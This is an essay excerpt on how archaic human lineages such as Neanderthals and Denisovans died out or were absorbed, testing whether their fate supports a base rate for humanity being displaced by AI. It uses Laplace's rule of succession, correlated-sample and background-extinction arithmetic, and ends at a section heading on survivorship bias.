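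The effects of a shared climate also varied from place to place. *Ecosystem productivity affected the spatiotemporal disappearance of Neanderthals in Iberia* found that Neanderthal tools disappeared from northern Iberia when plant growth and the number of large herbivores fell. Neanderthals lasted longer in the south, where food supplies were steadier. Modern humans suffered from the same changes, and their early Aurignacian culture disappeared from the area during a later decline. The important difference may have been that more modern humans could arrive from elsewhere.

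Other possible causes affected only one lineage or one region. The eruption near Naples could not have affected *H. floresiensis*, nor did drought on Flores affect the Neanderthals. Degioanni and colleagues mention that some Neanderthal mothers may have had blood types incompatible with those of their babies, which can cause a fatal disease in newborns. This would have mattered most in a population already close to the minimum size it needed to survive.

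The table shows how well the evidence supports *Homo sapiens* as a cause of each disappearance. "Supported" means there is evidence that *Homo sapiens* was present and affected the lineage's survival. "Possible" means there was contact, or the dates roughly match, but there is no evidence of an effect. "Unsupported" means the known dates do not match or the lineage has no usable end date. It does not mean that *Homo sapiens* played no part.

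| Lineage | Was *H. sapiens* present near the end? | Evidence about the cause | *H. sapiens* as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Yes in Europe, though perhaps not in every region | Earlier survival of similar climates; simulations with and without *H. sapiens*; falling food supplies | Supported, as one cause among several |
| Denisovans | Contact shown, presence at the end unknown | None beyond the comparison with Neanderthals | Possible |
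| *H. floresiensis* | Perhaps in the region, not shown on Flores | Drying of the island and decline of its prey | Possible |
| Late *H. erectus* | Not on present dates | Loss of climatic niche before extinction | Unsupported |
| *H. luzonensis* | Unknown | None | Unsupported |
| *H. naledi* | In Africa, but no sign of contact | None | Unsupported |
| *H. heidelbergensis* or *rhodesiensis* | Not outside Africa; unknown within it | Loss of climatic niche, if the lineage died out at all | Unsupported |

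## Were the vanished lineages lost or absorbed?

Killing, hunger and cold end a lineage by reducing its numbers. Interbreeding can end one without reducing the total number of people, if its members have children with a larger population until nobody's ancestry comes mainly from the old group. In this process, called *absorption*, the lineage disappears as a distinct population but part of its ancestry survives in another. Hoel's "All dead, except us" does not distinguish absorption from extermination. The distinction matters most for the Neanderthals and Denisovans, the two strongest cases in the record, because both have living descendants.

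### How much of their DNA survives

*Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* gives the Neanderthal share of ancestry in people outside Africa as 2 to 3 percent, and the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* gives it as 1 to 2 percent. The range of 1 to 4 percent, still often quoted, dates from the first draft of the Neanderthal genome in 2010. For comparison, a person inherits on average about 1.6 percent of their DNA from each of their 64 great-great-great-great-grandparents.

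Denisovan ancestry is much less evenly spread. In 2010 the geneticist David Reich and his colleagues estimated it at 4 to 6 percent in people from Melanesia, though some later estimates are nearer 2 to 4 percent. In mainland Asia it is usually well under 1 percent.

These percentages are for individuals, and different people carry different pieces. If two people each have 2 percent Neanderthal DNA from different parts of the genome, together they preserve 4 percent of the Neanderthal genome. *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India* (Kerdoncuff, Skov and colleagues, 2024) pooled the fragments from about 2,700 Indian genomes. Each person had only 1 to 2 percent Neanderthal and Denisovan ancestry combined, but the pooled fragments covered about half of the Neanderthal genome and a fifth of the Denisovan genome. A worldwide sample would probably recover more, especially of the Denisovan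 genome, since Indians have relatively little Denisovan ancestry.

The two 2024 estimates for the main period of Neanderthal mixing, one by Iasi and colleagues and one from the Ranis genomes, both have a midpoint of about 47,000 years ago. The lengths of the Neanderthal DNA segments in the Ranis genomes show that the Ranis people lived 56 to 98 generations after the mixing. The researchers added 80 generations of 29 years, or about 2,300 years, to a radiocarbon age of roughly 45,000 years. All populations with Denisovan ancestry also have Neanderthal DNA from this period, so the Denisovan mixing must have come later.

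Only some Neanderthals contributed DNA to living people. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* compared Neanderthal segments in 4,091 living people with the available Neanderthal genomes. About four times as many segments matched western Neanderthals as eastern ones, and the closest match was a woman from Vindija in Croatia. Neanderthals from Belgium and France matched slightly less well, which suggests that most of the mixing happened outside northwestern Europe.

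### How dilution could end a lineage

A small, steady flow of immigrants can replace nearly all of a population's ancestry without the population shrinking or anyone dying early. Suppose that in every generation immigrants take the place of 1 percent of a population and have children with the rest. Each generation then retains 99 percent of the original ancestry that the previous one had. Half of the original ancestry is gone after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years at 25 years per generation. After 300 generations, or 7,500 years, only about 5 percent remains (0.99^300).

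In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025), Andrea Amadei, Giulia Lin and Simone Fattorini apply the same arithmetic to Neanderthals. They imagine a large set of identical Neanderthal tribes that receive small groups of *Homo sapiens* at intervals. If χ is the fraction of a tribe's breeding adults that newcomers replace at each arrival, the Neanderthal share of the tribe's gene copies after *j* arrivals is

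Neanderthal share = (1 − χ)^j

The arrivals are 50, 100 or 150 years apart, not one generation. The model needs gaps of at least 50 years so that each group of newcomers mixes in before the next arrives.

The team counts replacement as nearly complete when, for any given gene, 99 percent of people have two *Homo sapiens* copies. About 0.5 percent of the gene copies are then Neanderthal. For replacement to reach this point in 10,000 to 30,000 years, χ must be between 0.8 and 8 percent, or roughly one to eight newcomers per arrival in a tribe with 100 breeding adults. At one arrival a century, it takes 7,700 years with a χ of 6.7 percent and about 53,000 years with a χ of 1 percent.

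The result depends on several assumptions:

- The *Homo sapiens* population is so much larger that it never runs out of migrants.
- The newcomers include equal numbers of men and women and always join the tribe.
- *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthal genes are equally good for survival and reproduction.
- Each tribe stays the same size.

The last assumption conflicts with the genetic evidence of a sharp fall in Neanderthal numbers. The model also leaves out geography, so it can't represent regions where the two groups seldom met, and it omits climate and competition, which the team accepts may have contributed. Time is also a problem. For the process to finish in 2,000 years, roughly the length of the overlap in France and northern Spain, newcomers would have to replace about 12 percent of a tribe at each arrival, even if they arrived every 50 years.

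Amadei and his colleagues call their estimate conservative, because natural selection in favour of *Homo sapiens* genes would have sped up the replacement. But Reich points out in *Hypothesis* that the DNA Neanderthals received from our lineage in earlier encounters is unusually scarce in the biologically important parts of their genomes. This suggests that selection tended to remove it, which may have slowed any later dilution.

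*Neanderthals are Homo sapiens not a different species and may have disappeared* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, is otherwise sympathetic to the model but comments, "Mathematical models can only tell us what is possible, not what is true." Testing whether dilution actually happened requires ancient DNA.

### The missing mixed Neanderthals

If *Homo sapiens* had been joining Neanderthal tribes for thousands of years, late Neanderthals should have had a good deal of recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026) reports that none of the 16 Neanderthals from the past 50,000 years with usable nuclear DNA had any. By contrast, all 13 *Homo sapiens* from Eurasia whose genomes are more than 40,000 years old had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had Neanderthal ancestors only four to ten generations back.

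Amadei's team can answer that, on their model, most Neanderthal tribes would already have been largely *Homo sapiens* in ancestry by about 40,000 years ago, so anyone whom geneticists still identify as a Neanderthal must come from one of the few groups that had stayed isolated. This is possible, and 16 people mostly from western Europe are a small sample. But a tribe changing from almost entirely Neanderthal to almost entirely *Homo sapiens* would have spent many generations in between, and none of the 29 people is anywhere near an even mixture. The Neanderthal DNA in the Ranis people also comes from the same episode of interbreeding as the Neanderthal DNA in everyone else outside Africa. If tribes had been diluted separately, each region would have a different set of Neanderthal segments.

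The evidence fits absorption better if Neanderthals, or their children by *Homo sapiens* partners, joined *Homo sapiens* groups rather than the other way round. The genomes of the Neanderthals who stayed behind would then show no sign of the mixing. The Belgian study lists this as one possible explanation, along with mate preferences and lower survival or fertility among mixed children. It also notes that Neanderthals were widespread when the mixing happened, so any *Homo sapiens* DNA they received may have stayed in a few local groups that nobody has sampled.

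### Were Neanderthals a separate lineage to begin with?

All this assumes two separate lineages that later mixed. In March 2026 Reich proposed in *Hypothesis*, a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, that the Neanderthals themselves arose from an earlier mixture. He suggests that a population from the modern human line expanded between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago, helped by the Levallois technique, a new way of making stone tools. In his account, it outcompeted people in Europe like those whose bones were found at Sima de los Huesos in Spain, but absorbed so many of them that the resulting population, the Neanderthals, had about 95 percent local ancestry.

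Reich starts with a genetic puzzle. Only about 5 percent of Neanderthals' nuclear DNA came from the modern human line, yet all their known mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes did. Without natural selection, each had a 5 percent chance of taking over, so the chance that both did is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent.

Reich simulated Europe as a grid of 400 local areas to show how an expanding population could lose most of its own ancestry. Each area can support 20 local people or 40 newcomers, and the newcomers start in one corner. At the front of their advance they are outnumbered, so many of them have children with locals. These mixed families grow quickly, move into the next area and mix again. Within about a hundred generations, more than half of the ancestry in the expanding population is usually local, and by the end very little of the original newcomers' DNA remains. People in this population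 still belong to the newcomers' group because the simulation passes membership from father to son. They could also have kept the group's tools.

This explains the Y chromosomes but not the mitochondrial DNA, which almost always came from the local population in the simulations. The simulations matched the real Neanderthals only if the modern human type of mitochondrial DNA gave its carriers an advantage of at least about 5 percent, for which there is no direct evidence. If membership passed through mothers, the Y chromosomes would need a special explanation instead. Archaeologists also disagree about whether people invented the Levallois technique once or several times, and some European examples may be older than the proposed expansion. Reich presents no new data and describes the simulation as an existence proof, which shows only that the process could have happened.

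If he is right, the Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* were less separate than two branches of a family tree. Some geneticists also model our own species as a mixture, formed in Africa around 300,000 years ago from two populations that had separated about 1.5 million years ago. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* would then both have formed by mixing at about the same time, perhaps because of the same expansion. But 95 percent of Neanderthal ancestry would still come from a line that had separated from ours hundreds of thousands of years earlier, so they could still reasonably be called a lineage. The people of Sima de los Huesos are a harder case, because they would have disappeared as a group while supplying nearly all of their successors' ancestry.

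### Three ways to score a disappearance

People who disagree about whether Neanderthals went extinct often agree about what happened to them and differ over what "extinct" requires. There are at least three possible criteria:

- *Loss of a distinct population*: no group remains whose members get most of their ancestry from the lineage.
- *Loss of most ancestry*: most of the lineage's genetic material is gone.
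- *Loss of all descendants*: nobody alive descends from any member of the lineage.

| Lineage | Distinct population lost? | Most ancestry lost? | All descendants lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Yes | Yes in any one person, where about 2% remains; uncertain for humanity as a whole, since Indian genomes alone preserve about half | No |
| Denisovans | Yes | Yes in any one person, where at most a few percent remains; uncertain for humanity as a whole, since Indian genomes alone preserve about a fifth | No |

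The ancestry criterion is ambiguous because its result depends on whether it is applied to individuals or to everyone together. The Neanderthal fragments pooled from everyone cover half the length of the Neanderthal genome, but that figure overstates how much survives, because at each point the fragments usually preserve only one or a few of the versions that Neanderthals once had.

The descendant criterion is the hardest to apply to the other lineages. Nobody has recovered DNA from *Homo naledi*, *Homo floresiensis* or *Homo luzonensis*, so we can't compare their genomes with those of living people. Denisovans got a few percent of their ancestry from an older lineage that geneticists have not identified. People with Denisovan DNA may therefore descend from that lineage too, and it could be a species already listed as extinct.

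This criterion also gives odd results. The Ranis people were *Homo sapiens*, but their population has no known living descendants. By that standard they disappeared more completely than the Neanderthals did, although their species now lives worldwide. The Neanderthals who interbred with their ancestors have no known living descendants through the Ranis people either.

According to *Human dispersal into East Eurasia* (Abood and Oota, 2025), many researchers once thought Neanderthals had probably died out, since no living person was known to carry their mitochondrial DNA. But a woman's mitochondrial type ends if she has only sons, even though she may have many descendants. Reich reasons that a type that enters a population at 2 percent will most likely be lost by chance.

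### Does absorption count as survival?

Joshua Akey, whose team found the earlier episodes of interbreeding, avoids the word "extinction" because he thinks Neanderthals "were largely absorbed", according to Princeton University's *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans*. Following an idea from the anthropologist Fred Smith, he thinks Neanderthal populations slowly shrank until the last survivors joined modern human communities. Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks also argue that modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals more than they replaced them, according to National Geographic (2014). *Why Evolution Is True* says the two were almost certainly one species. On that view, no species ended when they merged, and the Neanderthals are among the ancestors of most people alive today.

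But a 2 percent genetic remainder does not mean the Neanderthals survived as a people. Nobody now lives as a Neanderthal, and their tool traditions ended. Any languages, skills and stories they had are also lost, unless *Homo sapiens* learned some of them, since DNA could not have preserved them. If Reich's hypothesis is true, culture can survive largely without ancestry, because the expanding population kept its tools and group identity with only 5 percent of its original ancestry. The last Neanderthals, by contrast, left some ancestry but no recognisable culture.

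The DNA also doesn't show that most Neanderthals joined *Homo sapiens* groups. Amadei's team cites estimates of 5,000 to 30,000 for the effective size of the *Homo sapiens* population in Eurasia. If 2 percent of these breeding adults had been Neanderthals who joined, that would be 100 to 600 people. Akey's team puts the effective Neanderthal population at 2,400, so about 4 to 25 percent of it would be enough to explain the Neanderthal ancestry of living people. This is only a rough guide because the mixing lasted many generations. The original contribution was probably larger, since selection removed some Neanderthal DNA soon afterwards. Other Neanderthals joined *Homo sapiens* groups that later died out. Even so, a small minority could have left all the Neanderthal DNA that exists today, while the rest died without descendants.

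The right criterion depends on the question. A geneticist asking where living people's DNA came from can reasonably say that Neanderthals survive in us. Someone who cites Neanderthals as a warning is usually asking whether a people can survive as a distinct population alongside a more successful one, so the relevant outcome is the loss of that population. Hoel's readers would not be much reassured to learn that humanity would end but leave a 2 percent trace in its successors, even if humans and machines had some equivalent of shared children.

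Absorption may also have been the last stage of a decline with other causes. If competition or a worsening climate left a few families with no partners of their own kind, joining a *Homo sapiens* band may have been their only way to have children.

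## What rate can so few and so connected cases support?

People have drawn two very different extinction rates from the hominin record. The crude count gives 100 percent, and the other rate, from a conversation on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about 6 percent, or one in 18.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collected reference classes for estimating the risk of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, including earlier inventions, known threats of human extinction and the effects of newly arrived species on older ones. When Freitas-Groff posted a summary on the Forum, a reader asked about the other human species. The reader thought that people facing AI were more like other humans facing *Homo sapiens* than like mammoths or lions, because people and AI would compete for more of the same resources.

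Freitas-Groff largely agreed, but he had looked into the question and found the base rate too unclear to be worth adding. His rough impression was that *Homo sapiens* might have wiped out one of about 18 *Homo* species. He did not count species that disappeared through interbreeding, and he followed Raia and colleagues in attributing most of the other extinctions to climate. He saw only the Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis* as possible victims of our species, and he found the evidence for *H. floresiensis* weak.

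The reader recalled that some scholars had also blamed climate for the extinction of mammoths and other large animals, an explanation that now has much less support than human hunting and settlement. Freitas-Groff replied that most *Homo* extinctions happened much earlier, but said he had not thought much about whether the comparison held.

### Two rates for two questions

The 100 percent figure is the share of other lineages that have disappeared for any reason. The 6 percent figure is the share of all *Homo* species that *Homo sapiens* may have killed off or starved out. The AI argument depends on a third figure, the share of lineages with a comparably intelligent rival that disappeared because of that rival.

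The one-in-18 figure is too low for this purpose because most of the 18 species never met *Homo sapiens*. *Homo habilis*, for example, died out long before our species existed, so including it lowers the rate without adding a case of contact. The total of 18 also depends on how finely specialists divide the fossils into species. Van Holstein and Foley give dates for only six extinct species of *Homo*, which would make the rate one in six, or 17 percent. The figure also depends on counting every extinction with an unknown cause as one that *Homo sapiens* did not cause.

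The table gives the rates for several versions of the question, using the seven lineages left on Longrich's list. It treats *Homo sapiens* as a supported cause of extinction for the Neanderthals and a possible cause for the Denisovans and *H. floresiensis*.

| Question | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How many lineages alive with early *H. sapiens* have disappeared? | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| How many of those seven did *H. sapiens* help to end? | 1 to 3 of 7 | 14–43% |
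| How many lineages known to have met *H. sapiens* have disappeared? | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| How many of those two did *H. sapiens* help to end? | 1 or 2 of 2 | 50–100% |
| How many *Homo* species did *H. sapiens* end, leaving out absorption? | 1 of about 18 | 6% |

The fourth question is the closest to the one the AI argument depends on, and it has only two cases. Most of the other questions have more cases only because they include lineages with no known rival.

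### Estimating a rate from an unbroken run

The raw rate is 100 percent both for two losses in two cases and for eight in eight. A formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century, the *rule of succession*, takes the number of cases into account. If an outcome has occurred *s* times in *n* independent cases, the rule gives the probability that it will occur in the next case as

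(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For an unbroken run of *n* losses, this becomes (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is the same as adding one imaginary loss and one imaginary survival to the real cases.

The rule follows from assuming that, before we look at any cases, every value of the true rate of loss, *p*, from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* losses in a row is pⁿ. After we observe such a run, each value of *p* therefore gets a weight proportional to pⁿ, which favours high rates. The average of *p* with these weights is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

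The same weights give a lower bound on the true rate. The probability that the rate is below *x* is x^(n+1), which equals 5 percent when x = 0.05^(1/(n+1)). There is therefore a 95 percent probability that the true rate is above that value.

| Losses and cases | Estimated rate | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 50% | 5% |
| 1 of 1 | 67% | 22% |
| 2 of 2 | 75% | 37% |
| 3 of 3 | 80% | 47% |
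| 7 of 7 | 89% | 69% |
| 8 of 8 | 90% | 72% |

Longrich's original eight lineages give an estimated disappearance rate of 90 percent, and a true rate below 72 percent would be surprising. The Neanderthals and Denisovans alone give an estimate of 75 percent, with a lower bound of 37 percent. Those two cases therefore favour disappearance as the more likely outcome but don't establish it.

The rule gives 50 percent before any cases are seen, so two disappearances raise the estimate by only 25 percentage points. With so little evidence, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. For some of his other reference classes, Freitas-Groff used an assumption equivalent to adding half a loss and half a survival instead of one of each. That would give 83 percent after two losses in two cases. But someone might start out believing that rivals rarely eliminate each other, as firmly as if they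 had already seen one loss in 20 cases. After two more losses, their estimate would be 3 ÷ 22, or 14 percent. After eight more losses instead of two, it would be only 9 ÷ 28, or 32 percent.

The same rule gives 2 ÷ 20, or 10 percent, for the one-in-18 count, with a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of about 23 percent. The lower bound for eight losses in eight cases is far above this, so the two readings differ because they count different things, not because small samples are uncertain.

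Laplace's best-known use of the rule shows another limit. He supposed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years and calculated odds of more than 1.8 million to one that it would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood the cause of day and night should be far more confident. The rule suits someone who knows only the tally, and knowledge of causes can justify a very different estimate. For the hominins, the relevant knowledge would be why the Neanderthals and Denisovans disappeared and whether the same causes would apply to us.

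### When the cases are connected

The rule of succession treats every lineage as a separate trial. But if a single drought killed two lineages, or a single population displaced them, the second disappearance adds little evidence. Researchers in other fields face the same problem when their observations come in groups. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, a paper about experiments on heart muscle cells, gives the example of 20 cells taken from each of 10 animals. Cells from the same animal tend to behave alike, so the 200 cells provide less information than cells from 200 different animals would.

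The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the connected ones. For a single group of *n* cases it is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where *r* is the correlation between cases in the group. If *r* is 0, the cases are independent and all of them count. If *r* is 1, they always have the same outcome and count as one. In the heart-cell example, with a correlation of 0.5, each animal's 20 cells are worth about 1.9 independent cells, so all 200 are worth about 19.

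For eight hominin lineages with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8. Using 1.8 instead of 8 in the rule of succession gives an estimate of about 74 percent and a lower bound of 34 percent. These figures are approximate because the rule is meant for whole numbers of independent cases, but they show how much the correlation matters.

| Correlation (r) | Effective sample size | Estimated rate | One-sided 95% lower bound |
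|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 90% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 85% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 74% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 68% | 24% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 67% | 22% |

Eight lineages with a correlation of 0.5 are thus slightly weaker evidence than two independent ones. Finding more lineages would hardly help, because the effective sample size approaches 1 ÷ r as *n* grows, so with a correlation of 0.5 it can never exceed two. Doubling the list to 16 extinct lineages would raise the effective sample size only from 1.8 to 1.9.

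Nobody can measure the correlation *r* for the hominins. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a paper on medical trials that assign treatments to whole groups of patients, defines this correlation as the variation between groups divided by the total variation. Calculating it requires several groups and outcomes that differ, such as some clinics where most patients recovered and others where few did. The hominins that lived alongside *Homo sapiens* may all belong to one group, and every one of them disappeared. Their outcomes don't vary, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

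A correlation of 0.5 is therefore only an illustration. The true value could be close to 0 if drought on Flores, cold in Europe and some unknown event in southern Africa ended different lineages separately. If the spread of *Homo sapiens* ended all of them, it could be close to 1, and the eight disappearances would provide about as much evidence as one. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, which deals with the same problem in surveys of patients, notes that there is no advantage in measuring more than one person in a group if they are all identical.

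Biologists face a similar problem when they compare related species. Thousands of mammal species have both hair and mammary glands, but *Evolutionary Sample Size and Consilience in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis* points out that each trait evolved only once in mammals, and living species inherited both. With only one evolutionary event to study for each trait, we can't tell whether one tends to lead to the other. A commonly used statistical model nevertheless yields support for a connection. Someone who treats every lineage that *Homo sapiens* displaced as a separate test of what happens between intelligent lineages may be making the same mistake of counting connected cases as independent ones.

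A defender of the base rate could object that *Homo sapiens* met different lineages in different places, sometimes thousands of years apart, and that each encounter could have ended differently. This is a fair point, but how much it helps depends on what we want to predict. If one tennis player beats eight opponents, we have eight results to help predict that player's next match. Those results tell us much less about how someone else would do in that player's place, because we have seen only one player win.

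The newcomer in the AI argument is a machine, not another population of *Homo sapiens*, so the number of different newcomers we have observed matters most. *Homo sapiens* is the only well-documented one. If *Homo erectus* replaced earlier members of its genus, as Van Holstein and Foley suggest, it would be a second.

This makes it hard to combine Hoel's claim about cause with a long list of cases. If *Homo sapiens* ended all eight lineages, the cases are relevant to the AI argument but may amount to a single event. They would be independent if each lineage had ended from a separate cause, but then most of them would not be evidence about competition between rivals. The argument would be strongest if several different newcomers had each displaced a comparably intelligent lineage, but the record contains nothing like that.

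### Would they have disappeared anyway?

Species die out even without rivals. *Background extinction* is the rate at which this happens when there is no special cause. If that rate were high enough, we would expect most of the lineages alive 300,000 years ago to be extinct by now, and their absence would need no further explanation.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used a simple model of extinction to estimate how likely natural disasters are to end humanity. In this model, a species faces the same risk every year, however long it has already existed. They cite studies of many kinds of organism in which this is a good approximation. If μ is the yearly extinction rate, the probability that a species disappears within *t* years is

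P = 1 − e^(−μt)

and its average lifespan is 1 ÷ μ. For a lineage with an average lifespan of a million years, the probability of disappearing within 300,000 years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26 percent. If eight such lineages were independent, the probability that all of them disappeared in that time would be 0.26 multiplied by itself eight times, which is about 0.002 percent. On average, about six of the eight would still be alive.

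The result depends on how long hominin lineages usually last. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a median of 620,000 years from the fossil record, which rises to 970,000 after a correction for undiscovered fossils. The formula uses the mean, which is higher because a few species last a very long time. If the yearly risk of extinction is constant, dividing the medians by 0.693 gives means of about 890,000 and 1.4 million years.

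Van Holstein and Foley's newer dates give a similar range. The extinct species they list lasted an average of about 500,000 years by the published dates and about a million years in their time-based model. The table also includes a shorter lifespan of 300,000 years for comparison.

| Average lifespan (years) | Basis | One lineage gone within 300,000 years | Two of two gone | Eight of eight gone |
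|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Deliberately short | 63% | 40% | 2.5% |
| 500,000 | van Holstein and Foley, published dates | 45% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 890,000 | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, uncorrected median | 28% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 1,000,000 | van Holstein and Foley, time-based model | 26% | 7% | 0.002% |
| 1,400,000 | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, corrected median | 19% | 4% | 0.0002% |

Even with an average lifespan of 300,000 years, eight independent lineages would all disappear only about once in 40 trials. The average could be that short, because dividing the fossils into more species gives each a shorter lifespan, and small island populations probably face a higher risk than widespread ones. But *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000, according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues.

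They also think that our own lineage probably drove some hominins to extinction, citing Banks and colleagues' study of the Neanderthals. If so, the recorded lifespans of those species were cut short. The true background rate would be lower than the fossil dates suggest, and ordinary turnover would be an even worse explanation for the eight disappearances.

Background extinction explains the older cases well. The list in the reply to kpurens went back to *Ardipithecus*, more than four million years ago. If lineages last a million years on average, one has about a 98 percent chance of disappearing within four million years, whether or not it has rivals. The disappearance of *Ardipithecus* is therefore almost no evidence about what intelligent competitors do to each other, and adding such old cases to the list makes the argument look better supported than it is.

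The later cases are more puzzling. The last secure traces of late *H. erectus*, *H. luzonensis*, *H. floresiensis*, the Denisovans and the Neanderthals all date from roughly the past 120,000 years. Suppose all five were alive at the start of that period and extinct 80,000 years later. If these lineages lasted a million years on average and went extinct independently, the probability of losing all five in that time would be about 0.0003 percent. If they lasted 300,000 years on average, it would be about 0.07 percent.

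These two figures overstate the case. The 80,000-year period was chosen to fit the known dates, and any group of events looks improbably close together if we draw the boundaries around it afterwards. A lineage's last known fossil also isn't its last member. The calculation for the full 300,000 years is a fairer test because it depends only on whether the lineages are extinct today, not on exactly when they died out.

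The low probabilities mean that at least one assumption is wrong. The lineages may have been unusually short-lived, the risk may have risen towards the end, or the disappearances may have been connected. A common cause that raised the risk for several lineages at once would explain the cluster best. The calculation can't identify that cause, because an unusually harsh climate and an expanding *Homo sapiens* population would produce the same pattern.

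But if the late lineages died out from a common, unusual cause, their extinctions are not independent. The stronger the evidence for such a cause, the fewer of them can be counted as separate cases in the rule of succession. The cluster can support the claim that something other than ordinary turnover was at work, but it cannot also count as five independent confirmations of a rate.

Both lineages known to have met *Homo sapiens* disappeared, but that alone is not good evidence against ordinary turnover. If lineages last 500,000 years on average, two of them would both disappear within 300,000 years about one time in five. The case that *Homo sapiens* contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance therefore depends on the evidence about causes.

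### A rate of what, and over how long?

The rates so far have been per lineage, with *Homo sapiens* left out. If we include our own species, nine lineages on Longrich's original list were alive 300,000 years ago and eight disappeared, so the extinction rate is 89 percent instead of 100. The change is small, but 89 percent is the right figure for someone who doesn't know in advance which lineage will survive.

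The rate also changes if the unit is a pair of lineages. Only three pairs in this group are known to have met: *Homo sapiens* with Neanderthals, *Homo sapiens* with Denisovans, and Neanderthals with Denisovans. In the first two pairs, *Homo sapiens* survived and the other lineage disappeared. In the third, both lineages existed for at least 250,000 years and had children together at least once, and there is no evidence that either displaced the other. Both disappeared after *Homo sapiens* spread into Eurasia. If we count the third pair as one in which neither lineage eliminated the other, there are two losses in three pairs, and the rule of succession gives 60 percent. These cases aren't independent either, since *Homo sapiens* is in both pairs counted as losses.

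Counting each period of contact as a separate case lowers the rate further. The Neanderthals survived at least two earlier episodes of interbreeding with our lineage and disappeared after the last one. One loss in three encounters gives an estimate of 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent. There may have been many other encounters that left no trace in the DNA, and most of those before the last one must have ended with the Neanderthals still alive, so the true rate per encounter could be much lower.

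None of these rates includes a time period. The eight disappearances took place over about 300,000 years. If the risk was constant, a 90 percent chance of disappearing over that period is equivalent to only about 0.08 percent per century, while the same chance over 2,000 years would be about 11 percent per century. Freitas-Groff dealt with this problem by keeping separate estimates of the risk over 10 years, over 50 years and per event.

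Biologists usually include a time period when they estimate background extinction. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* puts the rate for vertebrates at two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 0.02 percent per species per century. That implies an average lifespan of 500,000 years, the same as the average for hominins on the published dates. A lineage that is certain to disappear eventually can therefore still be very unlikely to do so in any particular century.

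To calculate a rate per century from the Neanderthals' history, we have to choose a starting date. The table uses a disappearance date of about 40,000 years ago, except in the last two rows, which use the estimated overlaps. Each approximate rate is 100 years divided by the length of the period.

| Start of the clock | Time until disappearance (years) | Rate per century |
|---|---|---|
| *H. sapiens* appears, about 300,000 years ago | 260,000 | 0.04% |
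| First known interbreeding, at least 200,000 years ago | At least 160,000 | 0.06% or less |
| *H. sapiens* settles in Europe | About 5,000 | 2% |
| The two overlap in France and northern Spain | About 2,000 | 5% |

The highest rate is about 130 times the lowest, although every row describes the same extinction. The first row includes long periods when most Neanderthals and most *Homo sapiens* lived on different continents, so it probably understates the danger from a close neighbour. The last row covers only the final overlap in one region, so it probably overstates the danger from contact in general.

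Each row is also based on a single disappearance, which is too few to estimate a rate well. If the risk was constant and one lineage disappeared after 2,000 years, the 95 percent range for the average time to disappearance of lineages in the same position is about 540 to 79,000 years. That corresponds to a risk of between about 0.1 and 17 percent per century. We can't narrow the range by adding the Denisovans, because nobody knows how long they lived beside *Homo sapiens*.

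"Not for long" could therefore mean a few centuries, several thousand years or a quarter of a million years, and anyone who uses the hominins to forecast the future of humans and AI has to say which. Even the rate from France and northern Spain gives a probability of only about 5 percent over the next hundred years. A much higher estimate would need evidence from outside the hominin record that AI would displace people faster than *Homo sapiens* displaced the Neanderthals.

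## Does it matter that the survivors do the counting?

Everyone who has counted the extinct hominin lineages belongs to *Homo sapiens*, the only surviving one. The base-rate claim requires a sample that isn't biased towards extinctions. This kind of bias is usually called survivorship bias, which *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) describes as treating those who survived an event as if they were typical of the larger group.

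Having the survivors do the counting raises four separate problems that are easy to confuse. First, the people counting could never have found their own lineage extinct. Second, a world where two lineages survived might not have produced anyone to count them. Third, writers may have chosen the Neanderthals as an example because they went extinct. Fourth, the survivors are the ones who interpret the bones and tools.

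### Our own survival

Anyone who asks the question belongs to a lineage that has survived so far. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point about species in general in 2005, in a passage that Thomas quotes. We therefore shouldn't count our own survival as an example of a lineage withstanding its rivals, because, given that we're here to ask, only the other lineages' fates could have turned out either way.

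Leaving ourselves out barely changes the extinction rate for Longrich's long list, but it matters more for a short one. If the list is only the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and *Homo sapiens*, leaving ourselves out raises the rate from two out of three to two out of two.

We also can't infer much about why we survived from the fact that we did. If the Neanderthals had outlasted us, their scholars could have listed *Homo sapiens* among the extinct lineages and concluded that Neanderthals were the more intelligent humans. A contest between equals leaves a survivor just as a one-sided contest does, so winning is no evidence that the winner was more intelligent.

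### A world with nobody to ask

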